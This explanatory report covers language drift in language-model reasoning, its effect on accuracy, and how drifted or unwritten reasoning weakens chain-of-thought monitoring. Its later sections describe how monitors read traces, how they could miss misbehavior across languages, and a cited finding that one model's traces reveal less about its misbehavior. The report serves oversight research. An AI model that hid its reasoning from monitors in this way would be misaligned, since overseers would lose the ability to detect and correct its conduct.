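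Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem written in Ukrainian. It reasons in Ukrainian in six of them and gets two right. It reasons in English in the other two and gets both right. The average score is 0.5, and subtracting it from each score gives the four correct attempts +0.5 and the four wrong ones −0.5. Half of the correct attempts are in English, while all of the wrong ones are in Ukrainian. Training therefore makes English more likely, although nobody asked for it. The next group of attempts will probably contain more English, which strengthens the effect.

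This happens only if the model sometimes tries English and does better in it. A model that reasons equally well in both languages gets no consistent push towards either.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows this drift in experiments. The researchers translated a set of grade-school math problems into five languages and trained small models on one language at a time, rewarding correct answers. The table shows accuracy on problems in the training language, and the share of words in the reasoning traces that were in that language, before and after training.

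| Model and language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |

In the Ukrainian run, Llama switched to English quite suddenly, between about steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy jumped at the same time. But Llama gained almost as much in Thai while still reasoning mostly in Thai, so a model can improve a lot without switching languages. Oddly, Llama switched away from Ukrainian but not Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. Chance may play a part, because a model has to happen to produce successful English attempts before training can reinforce them.

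Harder problems made drift more likely. Qwen kept 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps of training on the easy problems. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on a harder test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Some of that gain presumably came from practice on harder problems rather than from the drift.

Models can also learn to drift by imitating their training data. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) studied s1, a family of Qwen models that other researchers had trained on just 1,000 English reasoning traces. The original Qwen models answered math questions in the language of the question, even when the prompt included worked examples in English. After the extra training, they reasoned and answered mainly in English.

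Distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces, can also switch languages. Bajpai (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, found that two small models distilled from R1 frequently switched to English mid-reasoning, even when the prompt was entirely in another language.

### How much do models mix, and when?

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese-English models at different stages of training. (A different team compared moral verdicts in English and Chinese.) The study tested the models in both languages on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems at high-school to early university level, and counted every switch between Chinese and English in their responses, ignoring formulas. The table gives the results for Chinese prompts.

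| Model | Latest kind of training | Responses with mixing | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Predicting text | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | Example answers and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
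| DeepSeek-V3 | Example answers and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable rewards, with a reward for consistent language | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

None of these models mixed languages in more than 0.6% of responses to English prompts. This seems to be because English is their default language for reasoning.

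Training on example answers and human preferences reduces mixing, probably because people mostly write and prefer text in one language. Training with verifiable rewards seems to bring it back. The 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview is less dramatic than it sounds, since more than 95% of the text was still in Chinese.

R1-Zero doesn't fit the pattern well. It mixed languages less often than R1, even though DeepSeek had described mixing as R1-Zero's problem and trained R1 to do less of it. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token, which could hide occasional switches. When R1-Zero did switch, it stayed in the other language longer, and its responses contained about twice as much non-Chinese text as R1's despite far fewer switches.

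The models in the table differ in more than their rewards, so Li and colleagues call their conclusion about training stages preliminary. They also examined one small model at several points during training on verifiable rewards. It mixed languages in 25% of its responses to English math problems at the start, 73% after 800 steps and 100% after 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, consistent with the explanation above. By step 1,200 they scored slightly lower. This is fairly weak evidence, because the published percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a sample of only 64 responses at each point.

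QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in four main ways:

- It inserted a short phrase that was clearer or more compact in the other language. The English word "undefined", for division by zero, is one token, while two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous.
- It used English technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity".
- It used stock English phrases, such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer".
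- It changed language completely when it was stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

Bilingual people do the first two all the time. The stock phrases look more like habits from English training examples.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, covered more languages. They tested reasoning models on logic puzzles in six languages and on exam questions from 18 subjects, with 15 languages in all. A program identified the language of each line in a trace, and they measured the mixture by its entropy:

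entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is each language's share of the lines. Entropy is zero when every line is in the same language, and it rises as the shares become more equal. Because this method works line by line, it mostly misses the single-word insertions that Li and colleagues counted.

Models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. The distilled model R1-70B mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese in its reasoning about Arabic puzzles. Mixing also increased with difficulty. R1-70B's entropy, a measure of this mixing, rose from 0.11 for elementary mathematics to 0.32 for high-school and 0.39 for college mathematics. Science and mathematics produced more mixing than other subjects even when they were no harder for the models, perhaps because so much technical writing is in English. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt.

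### Quoting the question and thinking in English

A model that reasons in English about a Japanese question still has to refer to the Japanese text. Yong and colleagues found that when the model s1 was given questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were entirely in English. When it did mix languages, it usually quoted a phrase from the question and then discussed it in English, a pattern they call "quote-and-think".

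In one example, a robe takes two rolls of blue fiber and half as much white fiber. The model quoted the Japanese phrase for "half of that amount", worked out in English that "that" meant the blue fiber, and reached the correct total of three rolls. It also considered how the answer would change if the Japanese were worded differently. The model was apparently interpreting the Japanese grammar, not just looking up each word.

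Lin and Jurgens found the same pattern in CORE, their collection of about 7,000 traces from 15 models with prompts in 18 languages. Models often switched languages to quote the prompt or to translate part of it into a language with more training data. People also fall back on a stronger language, but for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts, the models' stronger language was often Chinese. These languages aren't closely related to Chinese and don't share its script, so similarity can't explain the choice. Lin and Jurgens don't identify the cause, but the mix of models in the collection could matter, since a model trained heavily on Chinese would probably switch to it more often.

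Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models using the logit lens, a technique that converts the numbers in a model's intermediate layers into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When R1-70B worked on Hindi puzzles, words in Latin letters dominated most of the layers, and Devanagari appeared only near the last ones. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin letters rose in the layers and in the written trace.

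This suggests that the model was already working largely through English and that its written reasoning reflected this. But the correlations, which ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1 for Arabic and Hindi, rest on only seven levels of difficulty, and any two things that increase with difficulty would correlate. The influence could also run the other way, because a model that is about to write an English word tends to show English in its layers.

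### Does changing the language change the answer?

Comparing mixed traces with unmixed ones can't show whether mixing helps. Hard problems lead to more mixing and more mistakes, so mixing could look harmful even if it helped. It could also look helpful if stronger models mix more. Studies that make this comparison disagree. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study of logic puzzles by Tian Xie and colleagues that found mixing harmful. *x1* (2026), which describes a model that adapts its reasoning language to the question, reports larger gains where mixing had increased, but the difference on one of its two math tests was only 0.26% against 0.21%.

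A better test is to control the language and see whether accuracy changes. Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 90.6%. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from Chinese college entrance exams. The model had probably seen many such questions in Chinese during training, so switching to English meant using its weaker language for them.

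Even the 5.6-point drop doesn't prove that mixing languages is better than using one. The model scored 92.6% on the English versions of the MATH500 problems, where it hardly mixed languages, so working entirely in English was at least as good. Blocking words can also lower accuracy by forcing the model into phrasing it wouldn't normally use, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers then tried to encourage only useful switches. They generated solutions with and without a switch at a particular point, and labeled the switch helpful, harmful or neutral depending on how it affected the correctness of the final answer. Of 2,670 labeled points from the entrance exam questions, about 76% were neutral, 14% helpful and 10% harmful.

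A probe, a small program trained on these labels, read the model's internal numbers and predicted whether a switch would help. It could block or force a switch while the model was writing. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the entrance exam questions. The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is still thin. Each entrance exam test set contained only about 24 questions, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test.

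Wang and colleagues instead restricted the script the models reasoned in, because software can tell scripts apart more reliably than it can languages. The table shows average accuracy on the logic puzzles for three models distilled from R1.

| Prompt language | No restriction | Own script only | Latin letters only | Chinese characters only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
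| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

Drift helped most clearly in Hindi. The models solved almost nothing when they had to reason in Devanagari, did much better when they could choose, and did best when they had to use Latin letters, so their natural drift didn't go far enough. In Arabic and Japanese, letting the models choose raised their scores by at most two points over using the language's own script, although Latin letters would have helped considerably.

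On English, French and Chinese prompts, models did about as well when free to choose which script to reason in as when made to use the prompt's own script. They did much worse when forced to use a different one. Scores on Chinese prompts fell by about 10 points when the models had to reason in Latin letters, so reasoning in English is not always best.

For Arabic, Hindi or Japanese prompts, allowing both Latin letters and Chinese characters was no better on average than allowing Latin letters alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a strong language rather than alternating between two. One exception is R1-32B, which solved 81% of the Arabic puzzles when it could use both Arabic script and Chinese characters, compared with 37% in Arabic script alone and 45% in Chinese characters alone. Wang and colleagues don't explain this result, and neither of the other two models showed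 as large a gain.

These were also fairly weak models. About a quarter of R1-70B's unrestricted attempts at Hindi puzzles never reached an answer, so part of the gain from Latin letters may have come from the model finishing more often. A stronger model has much less to gain from changing languages. On puzzles with seven characters, the full-size R1 solved 88% in Hindi and 98% in English without restriction, while R1-70B solved 30% and 74%.

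### Understanding the question matters more

Yong and colleagues varied the languages of the question and the reasoning separately. They steered the s1 model by starting its reasoning with a phrase in the chosen language and telling it to continue in that language. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 250 grade-school math problems.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
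| --- | --- | --- |
| Question in English | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| Question in Swahili | 59.6% | 44.4% |

Reasoning in English improved accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while asking the question in English improved it by 35 to 40. Much of the model's trouble with Swahili apparently came from misunderstanding the question, and reasoning in English couldn't fully make up for that.

The choice of reasoning language mattered much less for languages with plenty of training data. Making the 32-billion-parameter model reason in the language of the question lowered its accuracy from 91.2% to 90.5% for a group that included German, Japanese and Chinese, and from 80.8% to 73.4% for Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Reasoning in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French, partly because software splits Swahili into more tokens.

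English wasn't always the best language to reason in either. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better on Japanese questions when it reasoned in French or Thai (85.6%) than in English (83.6%) or Japanese (82.0%). But the test had 250 problems, so the gap between French or Thai and English is only five answers.

All of this concerns math and logic. On exam questions that required knowledge of a particular culture, Yong and colleagues found that reasoning in the question's language gave small and inconsistent gains. Drifting into English may therefore do little harm on such questions, but the results are too uneven to be sure.

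### Do mixed prompts lead to English reasoning?

Lin and Jurgens say their mixed-language reasoning traces contrast strongly with the results of Winata and colleagues, who found that models reasoned consistently in English on mixed-language questions. But each of Lin and Jurgens's prompts was in a single language, while every mixed prompt in the other study contained some English, which could easily have been enough to start the model reasoning in English.

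The models and tasks differed too, since Lin and Jurgens used seven datasets and a wider range of models. The two teams may also have described similar traces differently. A team that labels each trace by its main language would classify an English trace quoting a few Hindi words as English, while a team that labels every word would classify it as mixed.

The two findings are therefore compatible. For a Hindi-English message like the one about the slow laptop, the best guess is that a model will reason in English, since the only direct evidence points that way. To test whether the English words in the message cause this, researchers could give the same models the same question in Hindi, in English and in a mixture, and compare the traces.

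### Is frequent switching good or bad?

The evidence on how often languages switch also seems to conflict, but the studies measured switching in different places. Winata and colleagues measured it in the user's question and found that models did better on the more heavily mixed questions in CodeMixQA. Lin and Jurgens, who say their results contradict this finding, measured it in the model's reasoning. The extra English in the mixed questions may have helped models answer them, but this doesn't show whether a model should switch often while it thinks.

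Lin and Jurgens also report two different results. In CORE, the density of switching in the reasoning had no significant relationship with accuracy. The abstract's claim that dense switching goes with wrong answers comes from a second analysis of 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. This analysis covers different models, languages and questions, and it is large enough to detect the small effect it found.

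In the same analysis, responses with a more even balance of languages were more likely to be correct. This fits with the result on density if models do better with a few long passages in each language than with constant switching. Responses with reasoning mainly in English had about 54% higher odds of being correct than those with reasoning mainly in the prompt's language, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 61%.

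Lin and Jurgens found that accurate word choice in mixed-language passages was associated with correct answers, while fluent mixing was associated with wrong answers in both analyses. For instance, the models' reasoning about Burmese prompts read smoothly but often used the wrong terms. But another model rated the fluency, and its ratings matched human scores only moderately well on a separate dataset.

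The statistical analyses adjust for question difficulty and overall model strength, but they still only find correlations. A model may switch languages more because it is failing, as QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes did when it got stuck. Forcing that model to stay in one language wouldn't necessarily make its answer correct.

### When drift helps

Drift is most likely to help when a model understands the question but reasons much better in another language, and when the problem takes several steps to solve, as with the distilled models working on Hindi logic puzzles. The benefit is usually small when the model already reasons well in the user's language, and switching can hurt if the model's knowledge of the subject is better in that language.

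Models don't reliably reason in the language that works best. Rewarding correct answers reinforces whatever worked during training, which may not suit a later question. QwQ-32B-Preview kept switching to English on Chinese entrance exam questions, though staying in Chinese worked better, and the distilled models often reasoned too much in Arabic or Japanese on puzzles they could have solved in English.

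The experiments that controlled reasoning language used models from 2025 or earlier, most of them small. The strongest models of late 2026 may gain less from drift if they reason nearly as well in Hindi as in English. They could still drift, since a small advantage during training is enough to reinforce it.

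## What does language drift do to the people and programs that read the reasoning?

Suppose a user asks an AI agent in Hindi to tidy a shared folder, and the model's reasoning drifts into Chinese. Three readers may try to follow that reasoning. The user may read it to find out why a file has disappeared. A human reviewer at the company may read it after a complaint. A monitor, usually another AI model, may read it while the agent works and stop the agent if something looks wrong.

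The user may not understand any of the Chinese. The reviewer can get a translation, but it may lose important details. The monitor can probably read Chinese, but if its developer tested it mainly on English traces, nobody knows how often it misses problems in Chinese ones.

### Legibility and faithfulness

A trace is legible if its reader can understand it, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A trace can be one without the other. For example, the agent might write in clear Hindi that it deleted a file because it was a duplicate, when it would have deleted any file with "old" in the name. That trace is legible to the user but unfaithful. An accurate account in Chinese would be faithful, but the user couldn't read it.

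Drift into a language the reader doesn't know reduces legibility. Its effect on faithfulness is less clear. The experiments described below mostly suggest that drift reduces faithfulness too, but there is an argument that it could help. Some models seem to work largely through English internally, so an English trace might be closer to how they reach an answer than a Hindi one. Making such a model reason in Hindi could then produce a trace that a Hindi speaker can read but that is less informative.

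### What the user gets

The simplest remedy for the user is to ask the model to reason in their language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on six open models, using their benchmark XReasoning, which has 370 math and science questions in 11 languages. They first gave the models only an instruction to think in a given language. They then kept the instruction and also began the model's reasoning with a sentence, written in that language, saying it would think in that language. The table shows how adding this sentence changed the results for the two largest models.

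| Model and questions | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 distilled 32B, competition math | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| R1 distilled 32B, graduate-level science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| R1 distilled 32B, grade-school math | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, competition math | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, graduate-level science | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
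| Skywork-OR1 32B, grade-school math | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

With only the instruction, the models often reverted to English or produced fragmented reasoning in the requested language. Adding the opening sentence nearly always got them to reason in the requested language, but it lowered accuracy on the hard questions by 7 to 15 percentage points. That is a large loss for someone who mainly wants the right answer, though newer training methods have since reduced it.

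The 46.3% figure makes the problem look worse than it would be for most users, because it averages over every pairing of question language and requested reasoning language, including unlikely ones such as a Thai question with reasoning in German. When the two languages were the same, roughly two-thirds of the R1 model's reasoning on the competition problems was in the requested language.

The failures were concentrated in a few languages. When the model was given a French question and told to think in French, it reasoned in English about 97% of the time. The full-size R1 had the same problem with French. For Japanese, the model used Chinese about 80% of the time and Japanese only 9%. The language-identification software can misidentify text full of formulas, but a Japanese reader would probably still have found most of those traces hard to read.

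Accuracy doesn't always fall, either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the same two methods on general-knowledge exam questions in 15 languages. Many of their models also lost accuracy with the opening sentence, especially in Yoruba. But for the largest model, R1 distilled 70B, the average share of reasoning in the user's language rose from 24% to 87%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 69% to 71%. These questions depend more on knowledge than on long chains of steps, which may be why the reasoning language mattered less.

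It is also unclear how much users gain from a readable trace. Qi and colleagues assume that it increases trust and helps people check the answer, but acknowledge that they didn't test this with users. A trace for a hard problem can run to thousands of words, and few people will read it in any language. An accurate summary in their own language would serve many users better, and developers can provide one without changing how the model reasons.

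Language drift may affect people who mix languages less than others. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Hindi and English can probably follow a trace in English, but not one in Chinese. A measure that only checks whether the trace matches the prompt's language rates both traces as equally bad.

### What the reviewer gets

A reviewer is more likely to read the whole trace and to care about its exact wording. In Chinese, a writer can leave out the subject of a sentence, and nouns usually don't show whether they are singular or plural. *Yijing shanchu le wenjian* can mean "already deleted the file" or "already deleted the files", and it leaves out who did it. A translator has to choose a reading, such as "I have deleted the file" or "the user has deleted the files". The context usually makes the meaning clear, but a reviewer investigating missing files may be trying to find out who deleted them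 and how many were deleted.

Translation can also make a trace look more or less coherent than it was. This matters for interpreting the largest study of whether models' reasoning supports their answers across languages. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, collected about 65,000 traces from six models. The questions were multiple-choice, on history, politics and global facts, in English and five other languages. The procedure went as follows:

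1. The model reasoned step by step and chose an answer.
2. Translation software put any non-English response into English.
3. The researchers removed the final answer.
4. Another model, Llama 4 Scout, read what was left and picked the answer it seemed to lead to, or marked it inconclusive.

If the two answers differed, or the reasoning didn't point to a specific answer, the trace counted as a mismatch. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to estimate in Korean what share of the world's population lived in poorer countries. It reasoned that the share was considerable, suggested 40% or 55%, and wrote that it needed more data. A reader couldn't tell which option the model would choose.

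The table shows the share of mismatches.

| Model | English | Spanish | Ukrainian | Arabic | Hindi | Korean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
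| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 8.5% |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that mismatches are at least twice as common in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones. That holds for five of the six models, and the ratio for the sixth, Qwen 2.5 72B, is 1.9. Korean accounts for much of the gap, and without it the ratio falls to between 1.6 and 2.2. Script alone can't explain the gap, because Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, is close to Spanish for most of the models.

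When models answered correctly, Korean traces also had mismatches 6% to 9% of the time, compared with less than 3% in every other language. Models may reason worse in Korean, but problems with the translation or scoring could produce the same result. English traces were not translated, so translation errors could raise the rate only in the other languages. A Spanish speaker checked 30 translated Spanish traces and found errors in two. The paper reports no similar check for Korean.

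The judge also picked the same answer as the human annotators for only 15 of 24 traces, which makes it unreliable for measuring differences of a few percentage points. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Mismatches between the reasoning and the answer were much more common when the answer was wrong. In Hindi, for instance, they occurred in 12% to 27% of wrong answers, compared with 1% to 3% of right ones. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to check the answer, but a reviewer who can't read the reasoning won't notice it.

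All of these traces came from models answering in the language of the question, so the study doesn't show what drift does. It also doesn't measure faithfulness directly. A mismatch suggests that the written argument didn't produce the answer, but a match proves little, because a model could reach an answer first and then write a sensible argument for it.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

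Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. In one experiment with grade-school math problems, Zhao and colleagues altered a number in the last sentence of the model's reasoning, then had the model give its final answer. A model that relies on its written reasoning should tend to repeat the wrong number. The table shows how often that happened when the models reasoned in the language of the question.

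| Model | English | German | French | Japanese | Thai | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 distilled 7B | 56% | 57% | 46% | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| R1 distilled 14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 63% | 62% | 54% |
| R1 distilled 32B | 12% | 43% | 46% | 57% | 61% | 59% |
| R1 distilled 70B | 24% | 26% | 34% | 31% | 56% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The 14B and 32B models relied on their traces much less in English than in the other languages. The opening sentence had steered them into reasoning in those languages, and changing the resulting traces often changed the answer. This is evidence against the worry that steering a model into the user's language produces a trace that the user can read but the model doesn't rely on.

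A model that is good at English word problems may work out the sum from the question and ignore the planted error, which is the desired behavior, so these results don't show that English traces are generally less honest. Skill doesn't explain everything, since the 32B model should also be strong in Chinese but repeated the wrong number 59% of the time. The Qwen3 model hardly ever repeated it in any of these languages, and the researchers suspect that it had already seen the problems in training.

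Larger models also depended less on the last part of their traces. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the models have memorized answers or do more of the reasoning internally. In either case, a trace in perfect English or Hindi would give an overseer less information than it seems to.

### Can't a multilingual monitor just read Chinese?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning trace can be far more effective than those that see only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies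 and institutes, calls reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

Language drift may not be a serious problem for anyone with a good monitor. A filter that looks for English keywords would fail on a Chinese trace, but a current language model reads Chinese well. Models also tend to drift towards English and Chinese, which are among the languages they handle best. When a model reasons in English before answering a Swahili question, its reasoning is probably easier to monitor than if it had reasoned in Swahili.

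This objection is mostly right about comprehension. But a monitor also has to decide whether what it reads warrants an alarm, and that judgment could change with the language even when the monitor understands every sentence. The models Garg and colleagues tested refused more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones in Indian languages than in English. A monitor with the same weakness would raise more false alarms and miss more real problems. Those were fairly small models judging requests, so the effect on a strong monitor reading traces may be much smaller. But developers often want cheap monitors, and cheaper models tend to be weaker outside English.

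Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that models can get less out of the same reasoning when it isn't in English. They took traces that a 14B model had written in Swahili and Telugu and gave them back to it with questions in other languages. The model usually answered more accurately when they first translated the traces into English. The translation couldn't have added any reasoning, so the model was apparently better at using English text. Swahili and Telugu are much harder for such a model than Chinese, and using a trace to solve a problem isn't the same as checking it for misconduct. Still, developers could easily try translating the trace first and giving the monitor both versions, so that it can check the original where the translation is unclear.

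Mixed scripts can cause even strong models to fail. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in many languages, examined the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Script problems caused failures in 88 of 939 scenarios. Most often, the agent searched for a name in one script, such as Chinese characters, when the tool stored it in another. In many cases, the agent had noted both forms in its reasoning and still searched for only one. A monitor reading that reasoning could have wrongly assumed that the agent would search for both. A monitor that has to match a name in a trace against a log in another script could also make the agent's mistake.

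The Qi, Ovalle and Zhao teams did not test a monitor that looks for misconduct, so their results give only indirect evidence of how well one would work when the language drifts. A direct test would keep the conduct the same and vary the language of the trace. It would include traces that switch language partway through, since a monitor could do well on pure Chinese and pure English but fail at the switches. For each language, developers would need to know the share of bad traces the monitor catches and the share of harmless ones it flags. They would need both because a monitor that catches 95% of bad Hindi traces isn't much use if it also flags half of the harmless ones.

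Much of the material for such a test is already public. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues designed a set of tests and a measure of how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its trace. They released code for the measure and most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). Researchers could run the tests with the model reasoning in several languages, then translate the same traces and run the monitor again. Comparing the results across reasoning languages would show the total effect of changing the language. Comparing the results for the original and translated traces would show how much of that effect comes from the monitor's reading, because the underlying reasoning would be the same.

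Even if a monitor reads every language equally well, people still have to investigate its alarms and check a sample of the traces it passed. If the only reader of Chinese traces is another model, the reviewer has to trust that model's account of them. A company that allows drift should therefore have reviewers who read the languages its models drift into, or at least independent translations of the passages that matter.

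### When models don't write their reasoning down

Language drift is probably a smaller problem for overseers than reasoning that models never write down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) explains that monitors commonly review both an agent's actions and the text it uses to plan them. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

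One measure is how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing any working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems estimated to take about 6 minutes at most.

A developer can translate a drifted trace, even if imperfectly, but translation can't recover steps the model never wrote down. Even with every trace in flawless English, the developer could learn little about how the model solved a 40-minute problem.

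Better pretraining seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written trace when their base models are better at predicting text. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what their traces contain. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the traces of GPT-6 Astra, a released model, already reveal less about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

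This trend could also change the tradeoff that Qi and colleagues found. If a model does more of its reasoning internally, asking it to write the rest in a readable language should reduce accuracy less. Unfortunately, the readable trace would also reveal less of the model's reasoning. This is speculation, and it might not hold on the hardest problems, where models may still need to write out their steps.

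The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. This made monitoring easier in three models that had been deliberately trained to produce less useful traces. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been deliberately degraded. However, an informative trace isn't necessarily one that a particular person can read. It could still be in Chinese, so a developer with Hindi-speaking users and English-speaking reviewers would have to deal with the language separately.

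## How can consistency across mixed languages be measured?

A model can score equally well in English and in a Hindi-English mixture and still answer many questions differently. A tester has to compare the answers question by question to find these differences. Someone who speaks both languages could do this with a few hundred factual questions, each written in four matched forms.

| Form | Example |
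| --- | --- |
| English | Which city hosted the 1982 Asian Games? |
| Hindi | 1982 ke Asiai Khel kis shehar mein hue the? |
| Natural mixture | 1982 ke Asian Games kis city mein hue the? |
| Switch partway | Three English messages about the Games, then the Hindi question |

The Hindi and mixed versions should use the same script, because a change of script can also affect the answer. Testing each language separately can't show whether a model follows a switch, so the tester should save an English conversation, including the model's replies, and change only the language of the last message. The result should be compared with the same conversation ending with the English question. Bush and colleagues recommend including switches in both directions, across more than two languages and into a low-resource language.

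The tester should also run every form at least twice, each time in a new conversation. A model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

### Counting the changed answers

The two basic quantities are

disagreement rate = questions whose result changes / all questions

excess disagreement = disagreement rate between two forms − disagreement rate between two runs of the same form.

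Suppose a model answers 200 questions in English and in the mixture, with these hypothetical results:

| | Mixture right | Mixture wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English right | 126 | 14 |
| English wrong | 14 | 46 |

The model gets 140 of the 200 questions right in each form, so its accuracy is 70% in both. But 14 answers go from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, so the disagreement rate is 28/200, or 14%. If running the English questions again changes 12 results, the repeat rate is 6%. The excess is 8 percentage points, or 16 questions, and can't be seen by comparing the accuracy scores.

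With only 200 questions, this estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points if we treat the two rates as independent. The interval suggests a real effect but is too wide to rank two similar models. Four times as many questions would halve its width.

The table also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. If a model wrongly dates a treaty to 1820 when asked in English and to 1850 when asked in mixed languages, the user still gets a different answer. Counting every difference is better when answers are short enough to compare directly.

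### Which form to repeat

Repeating only the English questions can give too low a baseline for how much answers vary from run to run. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, found that this variation is greater when the question isn't in the language the fact was originally written in. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also reports significantly more variation in languages with less training data.

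Some simple algebra shows why repeating both forms helps. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p in English and q in the mixture. Two English runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two mixed runs with probability 2q(1 − q). An English run and a mixed run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from this last figure leaves

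(p − q)².

This is zero only when the model is equally likely to be right in both forms. If repeating the mixture changed 10% of results in the example, the average repeat rate would be 8% and the excess would fall from 8 points to 6. The other 2 points would come from the model being less steady in the mixture. That unsteadiness is still bad for users, so a tester should publish both repeat rates.

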